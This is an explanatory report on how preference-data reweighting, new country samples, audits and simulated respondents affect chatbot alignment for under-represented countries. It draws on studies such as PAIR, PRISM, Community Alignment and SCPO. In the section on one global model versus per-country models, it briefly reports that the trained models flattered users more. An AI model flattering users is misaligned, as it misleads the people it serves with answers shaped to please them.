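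## What does reweighting preference data do to a trained model?

Reweighting can bring a model closer to groups that supplied few ratings, but it can't represent a country that supplied none. In a simulation, copying an under-represented group's labels corrected a model's average prediction about as well as balanced labels did. In a test on real preference data, the model trained on weighted ratings beat the unweighted one in only 52% of comparisons. Weights can also lose their effect when a large network trains for a long time, and setting them requires information about users that preference data rarely include.

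### Copying labels from under-represented annotators

Post-stratification weights correct an average, but a developer needs a trained model. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, describe a simple way to use the weights in training. PAIR, short for Population-Aligned Instance Replication, has three steps:

1. Give each annotator their group's post-stratification weight.
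2. Multiply all the weights by the same constant, to set the size of the final dataset and keep small weights from rounding to zero.
3. Round each weight to a whole number and include the annotator's labels that many times.

The researchers tested PAIR on labels for offensive tweets. They assumed a population split equally between type A people, who are less likely to call a tweet offensive, and type B people, who are more likely to do so. In one dataset, six type A and three type B annotators labeled each tweet. Type A was half the population but two-thirds of the annotators, so its weight was 0.5 / 0.667, or 0.75. Type B's was 0.5 / 0.333, or 1.5. Multiplying both weights by 4/3 gives 1 and 2, so they included each type B label twice, giving every tweet six labels of each type.

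The experiment simulated both types of annotator using real labels for 3,000 tweets. If a share p of a tweet's 12 real annotators had called it offensive, a type A annotator called it offensive with probability p − β and a type B annotator with probability p + β, with β between 0.05 and 0.30. The real labels came from *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023), whose annotators were all in the United States, so the experiment contained no real differences between countries.

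The table shows the expected labels for a tweet that half the population finds offensive, when β is 0.30. Type A annotators call it offensive 20% of the time, and type B annotators 80%. The last row was not part of the experiment.

| Labels for the tweet | Expected share "offensive" | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 type A, 6 type B | 50% | 0 |
| 6 type A, 3 type B | 40% | −10 points |
| 9 type A, 3 type B | 35% | −15 points |
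| 6 type A, 3 type B, each type B label twice | 50% | 0 |
| 9 type A, no type B | 20% | −30 points |

The team trained RoBERTa, a fairly small language model, on each of the first four kinds of dataset. They then measured calibration as the gap between the model's average predicted probability and the real average. With unbalanced labels, this gap grew as β rose, but PAIR kept it about as small as it was with balanced labels.

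Accuracy at classifying tweets as offensive or inoffensive hardly differed between the datasets. This makes sense, because a model that puts a tweet at 70% when the true figure is 80% still classifies it correctly. When Eckman and colleagues measured the error tweet by tweet, the results resembled those for accuracy more than those for calibration. PAIR's demonstrated benefit is therefore in the overall average.

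PAIR did not reliably help with hate speech, which is rarer. For β between 0.10 and 0.20, even balanced labels gave a worse-calibrated model than unbalanced ones. The simulation may be the reason. If 5% of people call a tweet hate speech and β is 0.20, type A's probability can only fall to zero, while type B's rises to 25%. Balanced labels then average 12.5%, and the six-to-three mix averages 8.3%, which is closer to the 5% used as the correct value in the test. On tweets that divided the real annotators almost evenly, where this problem doesn't arise, PAIR appeared to improve calibration for hate speech too.

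Copying labels to give them more weight adds rows but no information. By Kish's formula, six labels with a weight of 1 and three with a weight of 2 are equivalent to (6 + 6)² / (6 + 12), or 8, equally weighted labels, although the adjusted dataset has 12 labels per tweet.

Now suppose type B people all live in countries where the product hasn't launched, so every label comes from type A. There are no type B labels to copy, and copying type A labels would leave the average at 20%.

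### Weights inside the loss

Instead of copying records, a developer can multiply each record's penalty by a weight. For a reward model, the quantity to minimize becomes

loss = −Σ wᵢ × ln P(choice in record i) / Σ wᵢ

Here P is the Bradley-Terry probability of the choice the person made. If all weights are equal, the weighted penalty is the ordinary average penalty. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) point out in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* that whole-number weights are equivalent to repeating records, so PAIR is a special case.

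In the example of the job abroad, 73% of home-country users prefer response A, compared with 36.3% of users elsewhere. A tenth of all users live in the home country. Suppose the company has 1,000 ratings of the two responses.

| Ratings | Weights (home, abroad) | Share for A after weighting | Best-fitting score difference, A minus B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 900 home, 100 abroad | 1, 1 | 69% | +0.8 |
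| 900 home, 100 abroad | 0.11, 9 | 40% | −0.4 |
| 1,000 home, none abroad | 1, undefined | 73% | +1.0 |

With 100 ratings from abroad, weighting puts the responses in the right order, but the 1,000 ratings then give an estimate only about as precise as 123 equally weighted ratings would. With no ratings from abroad, the company could still weight home users by age or education. But *TUR-DPO* (2026) notes that if the weights are unrelated to which response people chose, the estimated preference doesn't change. For example, weighting by age wouldn't change the estimate for this pair if young and old home users chose each response at the same rate.

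Developers can use the same loss for other purposes. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes giving less weight to annotators who contradict themselves, which addresses measurement error but not coverage error.

### A test on real preferences

The closest test of this idea used PRISM, the dataset of chatbot ratings from many countries. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) wanted its 1,394 raters to represent American adults, so they borrowed a method for choosing citizens' assemblies, in which a lottery picks a panel that meets quotas. The quotas covered ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The largest panel that could meet them had 145 people.

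They used the lottery in two ways. One model trained only on the ratings of a single panel. Another trained on everyone's ratings, with each rater's weight wᵢ set to their chance of being on a panel:

loss = Σ wᵢ × (average loss on rater i's comparisons) / Σ wᵢ

Averaging within each rater first means that someone who made 200 comparisons counts no more than someone with the same weight who made five.

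Sana and colleagues trained copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with direct preference optimization. They asked the models 3,000 questions based on 75 principles for AI behavior that about 1,000 American adults had written and voted on. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, ranked the answers by how well they followed the principles.

| Comparison | How often the first model won |
| --- | --- |
| Weighted ratings against unweighted ratings | 52.0% |
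| Panel of 145 against unweighted ratings | 61.8% |
| Panel of 145 against PRISM's own US-representative subset | 57.6% |

The 95% range for the first figure is 50.6% to 53.4%, so weighting probably helped, but only slightly. The panel did much better, which is surprising because the two methods are mathematically equivalent when averaged over every panel the lottery could draw. Sana and colleagues drew only one panel for training, and it may have done well by chance. The panel model also trained on each of its comparisons about ten times as often, because every model had the same number of training steps. But the ranking stayed the same when they trained the panel model for fewer steps.

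Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the United States. The panel matched Americans on the seven traits, so it relied on conditional similarity, the assumption that a British rater would answer like an American of the same age, religion and education. It still beat PRISM's US-representative subset. That could mean country makes little difference to these principles, or that the panel's advantage had little to do with resembling Americans. A comparison with 145 raters picked without quotas would help separate these explanations.

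### Training for the worst-off group

Population weights let large groups dominate. An alternative is to train for whichever group the model currently serves worst. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, choose the model that minimizes

max over groups g of L_g

where L_g is the average loss on group g's comparisons. During training, each group has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. After each example from group g, the algorithm multiplies that group's weight by

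e^(η × loss × N / N_g)

and rescales all the weights. N is the total number of records, N_g is the number from group g, and η controls how fast the weights change. Groups with high losses therefore gain weight, and dividing by N_g keeps small groups from falling behind merely because they have little data.

This can give a different answer from population weighting. The table applies both methods to the job abroad, for a reward model that has no information about where a user lives.

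| Training goal | Score difference, A minus B | Loss, home | Loss, abroad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fit home ratings only | +1.0 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Fit population-weighted ratings | −0.4 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Lowest loss for the worst-off group | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The worst-off group does best when the two responses tie, whether the home country has a tenth of all users or half. Neither group then gets its majority's preferred answer more than half the time. Ramesh and colleagues avoid this by adding the group's name to the prompt, so the model can favor A for home users and B for users abroad. The developer then has to know a user's group whenever the model answers.

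"Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF" tested its method on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, using GlobalOpinionQA answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each question, a country's most popular answer was the preferred response, and another answer, picked at random, was the rejected one. Compared with the same training without group weights, the method lowered the loss for the country where it was highest and narrowed the gap between countries.

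Of the five countries, Egypt and Japan apparently had the worst results, judging by the order in which the paper lists them. Japan had the most data, with 712 questions, and Egypt had nearly twice as many questions as China. Ramesh and colleagues conclude that these two groups were already harder for the base model. Giving more weight to countries with less data would not have addressed this, and would have made it worse for Japan.

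The method may lower average performance, and it has little advantage when groups are about equally large and equally hard to learn. Its main limit for coverage error is that it takes the maximum loss only over groups with data. If nobody in Indonesia has supplied a rating, the algorithm can't calculate a loss for Indonesia, so it can't identify Indonesia as the worst-off group, however badly the model serves people there.

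Later methods also need some data from each group. *PAFO* (2026) first trains a reward model on everyone's ratings, which mostly teaches it the majority's preferences, and then continues training on the minority's ratings alone. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* uses a global reward model to drop comparisons where the minority's ratings match the global model's. It also gives less weight to the comparisons where they differ most, to keep the new model from becoming too one-sided, but this lower weighting could weaken some of a country's most distinctive preferences. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) reports that, in a controlled setting, training separately for each type of preference narrowed the gaps between groups.

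### Do weights keep their effect in large networks?

Weighting makes some training mistakes count more than others. A large network may be able to fit every training example, leaving no mistakes to trade off. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, counting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights strongly affected the networks' answers early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, ordinary networks gave similar answers whatever the weights.

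The usual loss function explains why. Once a model fits a record well, the penalty is close to e^(−m), where m is how far the score of the correct answer exceeds that of the wrong one. Adding a weight w gives

w × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w))

A weight of 9 therefore has the same effect as reducing m by 2.2. This reduction matters when m is 3, but much less when long training has raised m to 30.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, show the early benefit of reweighting on handwritten digits. They trained a network on 100 images each of two digits and 10 each of two others. Without reweighting, the network took 183 training steps to learn to tell the two rare digits apart. With reweighting, it had made balanced progress on all four digits by step 70. In their theoretical model, training reaches the same end point with or without reweighting.

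Researchers have found several ways around the problem. Byrd and Lipton restored some of the effect with a standard penalty on large parameters, but they saw no principled way to choose the size of the penalty. Removing examples from one class instead of weighting them had a clear effect. Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the loss function, not the size of the network. When they used a loss that shrinks more slowly as m grows, the weights kept their effect, and accuracy on image tests was up to 9% higher than with the usual weighted loss.

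The problem also depends on whether the data contain contradictions. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* that, for linear models, weights continue to matter on data the model can't fit perfectly. No model can perfectly fit Eckman and colleagues' tweet data, because different annotators gave the same tweet opposite labels. Deployment feedback often lacks such contradictions because most conversations are unique. A large reward model could therefore in principle fit a Brazilian user's rating and an American user's rating separately, without learning how to weigh one against the other on a new prompt.

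Developers usually stop training long before the effect of the weights fades. Byrd and Lipton note that people normally fine-tune BERT, an early language model, for three or four passes, while the fading took more than 100. Eckman and colleagues used five passes, and Sana and colleagues used two for their weighted model. The evidence on model size is mixed. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) summarizes earlier findings that weights affect larger models less, but in Sana and colleagues' test, weighting helped the 8-billion-parameter model twice as much as the 1-billion-parameter model. Most of the research on fading used image classifiers with weights for each class, so it is uncertain how far it applies to reward models with weights for each country.

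### What user logs leave out

All these methods require knowing which group each rater belongs to. Sana and colleagues chose PRISM partly because public preference datasets rarely include this information. A chatbot's logs may record language and rough location, as Meta's did for AI Studio, but they seldom include a user's education or religion.

A company could ask users for the traits it needs to weight their feedback. Eckman and colleagues advise developers to identify the traits that affect both whether people take part and how they answer, collect those traits from annotators, and look up their distribution in the population. They warn that annotators sometimes give false information and that collecting personal traits raises privacy concerns. Chatbot users have less reason than paid annotators to fill in a questionnaire, and the users who do may differ from the rest.

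Even with complete records of users' traits, people who react would still differ from those who stay silent. For example, if half of all users were young, young people might still make up 80% of those who rate a cheerful response.

| Age group | Approval among those who rate | Approval among all users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Young | 90% | 60% |
| Older | 50% | 40% |

Approval is 82% in the ratings and 70% after weighting by age, but the true figure is 50%. Counting each person once, as Sana and colleagues do, would stop frequent raters from dominating, but it wouldn't show what users who don't leave ratings think.

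Weights are easier to use when comparing finished models, because a developer can recruit a limited number of raters and record their traits from the start. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) does this. It estimates how preferences between models vary with raters' age, ethnicity and politics, then weights the results to match census figures. A company could use a ranking weighted this way to decide which model to release, even if it couldn't weight the logs it had trained on.

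## How much can new data from the missing countries repair?

Ratings from a few hundred well-chosen people in a missing country can estimate its users' preferences to within about 5 percentage points, which no reweighting of home-country ratings can do. Teaching a model those preferences is harder. When researchers trained reward models on ratings from seven countries, each country's own ratings raised a small model's accuracy by 3.6 points on average and a larger model's by only 0.3. New ratings also reveal little about people's values if the responses people compare all express the same values.

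### What 400 people can show

Suppose again that 73% of home-country users prefer response A, which tells the user to decide alone about the job abroad, while 36% of people in a missing country do. The company would be off by 37 points if it applied the home figure to that country. A random sample of 400 people there would have a standard error of √(0.36 × 0.64 / 400), or 2.4 points, which gives a margin of error of ±4.7 points.

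Once the company has 400 answers from the country, the overlap condition is met, which no weighting of home ratings can achieve. The company then no longer has to assume that people there answer like similar people at home.

If the two countries differ a lot, a much smaller sample from the missing country would be more accurate than the home ratings. The typical error of a random sample of n people is about 50/√n points. The table shows how many people the sample needs to be as accurate as the home figure.

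| True difference between the countries | People needed to match the home figure |
| --- | --- |
| 37 points | 2 |
| 20 points | 6 |
| 10 points | 25 |
| 5 points | 100 |
| 2 points | 625 |

If the countries differ by only 2 points, the home figure is slightly more accurate than a sample of 400. The company can't know the size of the difference in advance, but a sample of 100 would reveal a large one. If the difference looks small, the company can combine the home figure with the sample result using the small-area formula described earlier.

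### Dividing a budget among countries

If the goal is one global average, the most precise plan gives country h a number of interviews proportional to

W_h × σ_h / √c_h

W_h is the country's share of the target population, σ_h is how much its people's answers vary, and c_h is the cost of an interview there. When variation and cost are similar everywhere, this means sampling each country in proportion to its population. If the goal is a usable result for each country, roughly equal samples are better, because precision depends on the number of people interviewed and hardly at all on the country's size.

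The next table shows plans for dividing 2,500 interviews among the five countries missing from the earlier six-country example, with the margin of error in percentage points for an answer near 50%. The third plan is a compromise that makes each country's sample proportional to the square root of its population.

| Country | By population | Equal samples | By square root |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
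| China | 1,076 (±3.0) | 500 (±4.4) | 817 (±3.4) |
| India | 978 (±3.1) | 500 (±4.4) | 779 (±3.5) |
| Indonesia | 196 (±7.0) | 500 (±4.4) | 348 (±5.3) |
| Pakistan | 137 (±8.4) | 500 (±4.4) | 292 (±5.7) |
| Russia | 113 (±9.2) | 500 (±4.4) | 264 (±6.0) |
| All five, weighted by population | ±2.0 | ±2.6 | ±2.1 |

The square-root plan barely reduces the precision of the overall average and cuts Russia's margin of error by a third. International surveys tend to use more equal sample sizes than this plan does. In the World Values Survey data that *ACE-Align* (2026) uses, India has 1,692 respondents and Chile 1,000, although India has about 70 times as many people. Some researchers use far fewer responses. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) follows the psychologist Geert Hofstede's recommendation of 50 per population, which would give a margin of error of ±14 points on a yes/no question.

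A company with 99 missing countries also has to decide how many of them to visit. Suppose these countries have equal numbers of users and approval rates that typically differ from the overall average by 20 points. The company can afford 2,475 interviews and picks the countries at random.

| Plan | Margin for each country visited | Margin for the average of all 99 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 countries, 495 people each | ±4.4 points | ±17.2 points |
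| 25 countries, 99 people each | ±9.8 points | ±7.1 points |
| 99 countries, 25 people each | ±19.6 points | ±2.0 points |

To estimate the global average, interviewing a few people in each of many countries works far better than interviewing many people in a few countries. Visiting 25 countries also gives the company a fair estimate of how much countries differ, which it needs to judge its predictions for the other 74.

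Measuring preferences this way costs much less than collecting enough of them to train on. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) puts the cost of one annotated preference pair at $0.10 to $0.70. Christian and colleagues needed roughly 100,000 pairs to remove most of what a reward model had inherited from its base model. At that price, 100,000 pairs from each of 99 countries would cost between $1 million and $7 million in total. The real cost would be higher, because Skywork used fewer than 20 trained annotators and did not have to recruit a cross-section of any country. Quantity alone may not help, since performance hardly improved when the Skywork team added 12 million uncurated pairs to its data.

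### PRISM

PRISM, the dataset behind several experiments described earlier, was the first large attempt to collect people's chatbot preferences from around the world. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used Prolific, a website for paid studies, to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries. In late 2023 these people held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and gave 68,371 ratings on a scale from 1 to 100. The team also recorded each person's background and how they wanted AI to behave.

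PRISM recruited about 300people in the United States and about 300 in the United Kingdom to match each country's census on age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere it ran 33 separate country studies, with quotas set so that each world region had a similar number of participants. It therefore covered many countries but had few people from most of them. The United States and the United Kingdom still supplied over 40% of participants, and everyone had to speak English.

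Where participants came from affected what they discussed. Americans asked about abortion more often than participants from any other region. A company with feedback only from outside the United States might therefore have too few comparisons on abortion, just as a company with feedback only from Americans might have too few on subjects that matter elsewhere.

Model rankings also varied by region. One version of Llama ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than among all participants, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of this variation is probably noise, because Kirk and colleagues found that rankings from random groups of 100 people also varied a lot.

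In another experiment, small groups chose a model for everyone, and the researchers checked how well the choice suited other participants. Groups of 10 or 20 chose worse models than groups of 100. All-male groups tended to choose models that suited other people less well. A group of 100 white Americans chose better for the American sample as a whole than a representative group of 100 did, but worse for non-white participants. So a model can suit a population well on average and still be worse for a minority, even when a fairly large group chose it.

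### Community Alignment and responses that are too alike

Meta's Community Alignment dataset covers fewer countries than PRISM but has more data from each person, with a median of 67 comparisons per annotator against PRISM's 19. Its 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India made 233,319 comparisons, 66% of them in languages other than English. Meta hired them through a data-labeling platform for $28 to $90 an hour. A subset of 2,215 people is balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, though the researchers avoid calling it representative.

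Before collecting these data, the researchers had found that language models produce too narrow a range of responses, a problem that more raters would not solve. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports a YouGov survey of nationally representative samples in the same five countries, with 15,000 participants in total. For each everyday prompt, participants chose among four model responses. The team had curated each set so that two responses reflected opposing values, such as religious tradition and secular reasoning, or economic security and personal autonomy. People's choices varied widely in every country. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their responses leaned toward secular reasoning and personal autonomy, and they matched only 41% of people's preferences.

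Annotators usually compare responses that a model has written. If every response tells a grieving user that healing takes time, an annotator who would prefer a religious answer can only choose the secular one they dislike least, and the data won't record their preference for a religious answer.

On average, only 15% of sets of four ordinary responses included at least one with traditional values. If 400 people in a missing country each judged one such set, only about 60 could choose a traditional response. The margin of error for their preference would be about ±13 points, compared with ±5 if all 400 had that choice.

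To remedy this, the team asked one model to write four responses "that represent diverse values." This raised the share of sets with a traditional response from 15% to 60%, so 240 of the 400 people would have a useful choice.

To test whether this improves training, the researchers had GPT-4o act as a rater, picking one response from each pair according to a fixed value, such as tradition. Models fine-tuned on its choices between ordinary responses, even from 21 different models, beat the originals on that value only about half the time. When the responses were deliberately varied, the fine-tuned models won about 70% to 90% of comparisons.

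The experiment is strong evidence that similar responses can hide a difference in values. But it doesn't show how well training on varied responses would satisfy real people, because GPT-4o both chose the preferred responses and judged the results. Deployment feedback may hide differences in values even more, since a user who sees one response and presses a thumbs button has no alternative to choose.

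### Training a reward model for each country

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* directly tests what local ratings add. The researchers started from a "global" reward model trained on broad preference data, then used PRISM ratings from Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada to train a separate reward model for each country. They measured how often each country's model predicted the choices of people whose ratings were not in its training data.

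Their method, SCPO, drops most pairs on which the global model already agrees with the country's raters and gives less weight to the pairs on which the two disagree most. The table shows average accuracy across the seven countries for a small reward model and a larger one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Training on the country's ratings | Small model | Larger model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (global model) | 58.6% | 62.6% |
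| All ratings, counted equally | 62.1% | 62.9% |
| Only pairs that the global model got wrong | 46.9% | 39.1% |
| All ratings, weighted | 61.1% | 63.0% |
| SCPO, default settings | 62.7% | 61.4% |
| SCPO, tuned settings | 63.4% | 61.8% |

For the small model, most of the gain came from having local ratings at all, and tuned SCPO added 1.3 points. For the larger model, local ratings made little difference and full SCPO reduced accuracy. Averages also hide failures in particular countries. Training on all South African ratings lowered accuracy for South Africa by about 2 points in both models.

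The third row shows why a company can't train only on the examples that the global model gets wrong for a country. A model trained this way learns to reverse the global model's judgments, including the many that people in the country share.

The researchers also tested the small model only on pairs where the country's raters had disagreed with the global model, so the global model's error rate on these pairs was 100% by definition. After training on all the country's ratings, the small model still got 73% wrong, and tuned SCPO got 71% wrong. Some errors are desirable, because the raters may have made mistakes or rewarded a malformed response. But if many of these disagreements reflect real differences between countries, training on the local ratings corrected only a minority of them.

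SCPO did better on GlobalOpinionQA, where it raised the average similarity between reward scores and national opinion from 0.83 to 0.90 across Chile, Australia, Mexico and Canada. The team left out New Zealand and Israel because SCPO had done worse for those countries on PRISM, so the result is probably too favorable.

### How much local data does a model need?

In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) studied how models' cultural knowledge changes with the amount of local preference data. Native speakers rated responses to 3,490 questions, most about Chinese, Arab or Japanese culture. The team trained models on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the Chinese preference pairs. Scores generally rose with more data, and 25% was enough for a clear improvement, especially in smaller models.

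With all the data, the gains varied by model. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 10 by how well they matched a human reference.

| Model | Chinese culture | Arab culture | Japanese culture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.28 → 7.61 | 4.61 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.97 |
| Gemma2-9B | 6.49 → 6.89 | 5.33 → 5.84 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 3.78 → 4.88 | 3.30 → 3.86 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.38 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

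Guo and colleagues conclude that preference training helps little when a model starts with weak knowledge of a culture. Mistral's results fit that conclusion, but Llama started almost as low on Chinese culture and gained the most. Better evidence comes from their tests of extra pretraining on Japanese text, which raised Llama's score on Japanese culture from 2.63 to 5.69. The preference data then raised it to 6.01. A company that finds its model weak on a missing country may therefore gain more from text than from ratings.

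Another of their experiments compared training on pairs about the local culture with training on pairs about other cultures. Training only on pairs about other cultures lowered scores on local questions, while an equal mix did best. However, the experiment varied the topic of the questions, not where the raters lived.

Knowing a country's customs is also different from sharing its values. Only some of the questions asked for opinions, and as few as two people rated the responses for a culture. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) tested how well models reproduce different countries' values. It found that preference training didn't systematically improve accuracy or balance between countries. Human preferences preserved accuracy more consistently than preferences from GPT models, but didn't consistently improve the balance.

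### Errors that new data bring

A company that recruits online will mostly reach educated people in cities, and in some countries it will reach hardly anyone. *PLURAL* could not find enough evaluators in Malaysia and Zimbabwe on Prolific.

In the invented example with pensions, 20% of the missing country's users have a degree. Response A is preferred by 49% of those users and 34% of the rest, so 37% prefer it overall. If 70% of a 400-person panel have degrees, the panel's figure is 44.5%. Reweighting is useful again because both groups now appear in the data. Weighting by education brings the figure back to 37%, as long as panel members without degrees answer like other people without degrees. But it also makes the 400 answers only as precise as 183 unweighted ones, with a margin of error of ±7 points. If everyone on the panel has a degree, the figure is 49% and weighting by education can't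 correct it.

Language can also bias the results. The SCPO researchers trained their models on English conversations and warn that these models may not suit Spanish speakers in Chile and Mexico or Hebrew speakers in Israel. Translation solves only part of this, because a phrase such as "keep talking until the family agrees" may sound respectful in one language and like nagging in another. Models can also express different values in different languages. In the Community Alignment study, some models gave more traditional responses in Hindi than in English, so Indians who rated translated English responses would be judging text that the model might not write in Hindi.

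People also differ in how they use rating scales, which survey researchers call *response style*. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that scores are harder than rankings to compare between people. Comparing two responses avoids this problem but loses the strength of the preference. In the SCPO data, a Chilean rater's scores of 94 and 93 for two answers about cheating in exams became a preference pair just like an Israeli rater's scores of 100 and 12.

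A question can also mean different things in different places. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) notes that some scholars doubt whether even the big values surveys get comparable answers across countries. A job abroad may be a two-hour train ride away for a Belgian, but it may mean years of separation for a Filipino. Two such raters could have the same values and still choose different advice. The company could specify the distance in the prompt or ask raters to explain their choices, which Community Alignment's annotators did for 44% of their comparisons.

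### Audit samples

An *audit sample* is a small, carefully drawn sample from a missing country that the company uses to measure error rather than to train the model. Suppose the company weights its home ratings by education to predict that 69% of people in the missing country prefer A. It then asks 400 randomly chosen people there, and 37% prefer A. The prediction is 32 points too high, give or take 5, so the weighting has failed.

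If the company had predicted 40%, the audit could not distinguish its 3-point error from chance. The sample size therefore depends on how large an error the company is willing to miss. To have an 80% chance of detecting an error, it needs roughly these numbers:

| Error in the prediction | People needed |
| --- | --- |
| 20 points | 50 |
| 10 points | 180 |
| 5 points | 730 |
| 3 points | 2,000 |

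For an audit, a random sample matters more than a large one. *nonprobsvy* (2025), a paper on software for correcting volunteer surveys, lists high cost as a drawback of random samples, but sampling only a few hundred people keeps the cost down. An audit of volunteers could miss the same kinds of people as the training data, so a failed correction could appear to work.

The company should also audit the finished model. Ryan and colleagues found with the chatbot Starling that a reward model's bias does not always carry over to the model trained with it, so an improvement in the reward model might not either. People in the missing country could compare answers from the old and new models without knowing which is which. The prompts should cover several subjects, since a correction that works for tone could fail for questions about family duty.

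If engineers keep adjusting the model until it matches an audit's results, the match shows only that they fitted the model to those questions. The company should therefore hold back some people and questions for a final check.

A company can also use an audit to adjust an estimate. *Governance by Evidence* (2025), a study in an unrelated field, used software to classify 19,405 publications, then had people check 1,000 of them, drawn in proportion from two databases. Correcting for the errors they found cut some of the software's counts by more than half. For a chatbot, using the same adjustment for all subjects would be risky, because coverage error can be 46 points on one question and 2 on another.

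Audits may not need repeating with every release. When the PRISM team contacted participants again after two years, 92% of the 530 who returned said their original description of how AI should behave still reflected their preferences. But those who returned may have had more stable views than those who didn't, and general wishes for AI may change less than opinions on a divisive subject.

### One global model or one for each country?

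New data can go into a single model for everyone or into models that adapt to each country. A single model is simpler and can learn from all the ratings at once. But if countries disagree, a model that averages their preferences may suit none of them.

*PRISM-X*, the closest comparison involving real people, adapted models to individuals instead of countries. The 530 returning participants talked to four models without knowing which was which. One was a standard Llama model, another had trained on everyone's PRISM ratings together, a third had also learned each person's own preferences, and the fourth received a description of the person in its instructions.

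| Model | Average rating compared with the standard model (0–100 scale) |
| --- | --- |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | +4.3 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings, adapted to the person | +5.8 |
| Given a description of the person | −3.6 |

Most of the benefit came from the pooled ratings, and adapting to each person added only 1.5 points. That favors a single model trained on diverse feedback, but the pooled model's advantage shrank considerably once the researchers adjusted for its longer answers. Both trained models also flattered users more. The participants were mostly Western, so the experiment may understate what adaptation would add for people in countries with very different values.

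PLURAL gives a more favorable result for country models. It used language models to turn survey answers from 100 people in each of 20 countries into preference pairs, then trained separate models for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. On a test of nine cultural traits, these models came closer to their countries' profiles than the alternatives, which included telling a model where the user lives and training on Community Alignment. The error fell by up to 27.7%. However, an AI judge scored the answers, and the profiles came from surveys of middle managers. The conversion also lost some information. A simple classifier identified a person's country 89% of the time from their survey answers but 78% from the generated pairs.

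Country models also have a limit, because most disagreement is between people in the same country. Kirk and colleagues found that when American participants chose from four of 21 models, even the most popular model was their first choice only 45% of the time. *Hidden Consensus* (2026), which examines feedback from Malaysia, points out that a diverse group of annotators can still produce a reward model that reflects a single view if the developer reduces their disagreement to one score. A Malaysian model trained that way would correct the error of using American ratings but could still leave out the views of a large minority of Malaysians.

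## Can simulated respondents stand in for missing countries?

Simulated respondents can make estimates from a real sample of a missing country slightly more precise, but the tests so far don't support using them to replace that sample. Naming a country in the prompt usually brings a language model's answers closer to that country's opinions, though often not very close. In a US test, researchers used about 100 real answers to correct simulations that were badly wrong. The corrected simulations added at most as much precision as 14 more real respondents would have.

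### The proposal and its circularity

In *silicon sampling*, researchers describe a person to a language model, such as a 45-year-old woman in rural Indonesia, and ask the model to answer as her. A company could ask simulated Indonesians to choose between two chatbot responses and use their choices as preference data. This takes minutes, and the company can ask questions that no survey has asked.

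Simulated respondents may be biased because the company's own model has already learned from home-country feedback. In the example of the job abroad, 73% of home-country users and 36% of people in a missing country prefer response A. Suppose the model's pretraining text included enough writing from the missing country that, before any feedback training, the model picks A exactly 36% of the time when it answers as people from there. The home ratings favor A by about 1 in log-odds. If training shifts the model's answers by that amount regardless of whom it is imitating, the odds of A rise from 0.56 to 0.56 × e, or 1.53, and the simulated respondents pick A 60% of the time. A company that trained its next model on these answers would be treating home-country opinion as evidence from abroad.

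Real training may have a weaker effect, because feedback on advice might barely change how a model answers when it imitates someone. The company could also use a base model, which has had no feedback training. But pretraining text has its own gaps, and outsiders may have written much of the text about a country. Another developer's chat model would be a safer choice only if its feedback came from different people.

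Researchers could measure the circularity by simulating several countries with the same model before and after training it on one country's feedback. None of the studies below did this, so they show how accurate simulation is but not how much of the error came from feedback.

### Prompting by country and language

*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found that when models were asked to answer as a "typical person," their answers resembled those of Catholic European countries. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* tested ways to bring eight models' answers closer to those of a particular country. It asked each model what percentage of people would choose each option in 144 World Values Survey questions.

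The table shows the average error for two countries. For a yes/no question, an error of 10 means 10 percentage points. For longer scales, it means the simulated answers would have to move a tenth of the scale's length, on average, to match the real ones.

| Prompt | China, eight models | China, GPT-5 | Germany, GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English, no country named | 18.8 | 16.5 | 11.7 |
| Local language, no country named | 16.4 | 14.0 | 12.0 |
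| English, answer as someone from the country | 16.4 | 10.5 | 8.7 |
| Local language, answer as someone from the country | 14.1 | 10.2 | 8.7 |
| The same, plus the country's real results on five questions | 12.3 | 9.6 | 7.8 |

Writing the prompt in the local language reduced the error in more than 82% of 240 comparisons across ten countries. For GPT-5, the strongest model in the test, naming the country helped more than changing the language. Durmus and colleagues found no benefit from changing the language in 2023, but they tested one older model and measured its opinions differently.

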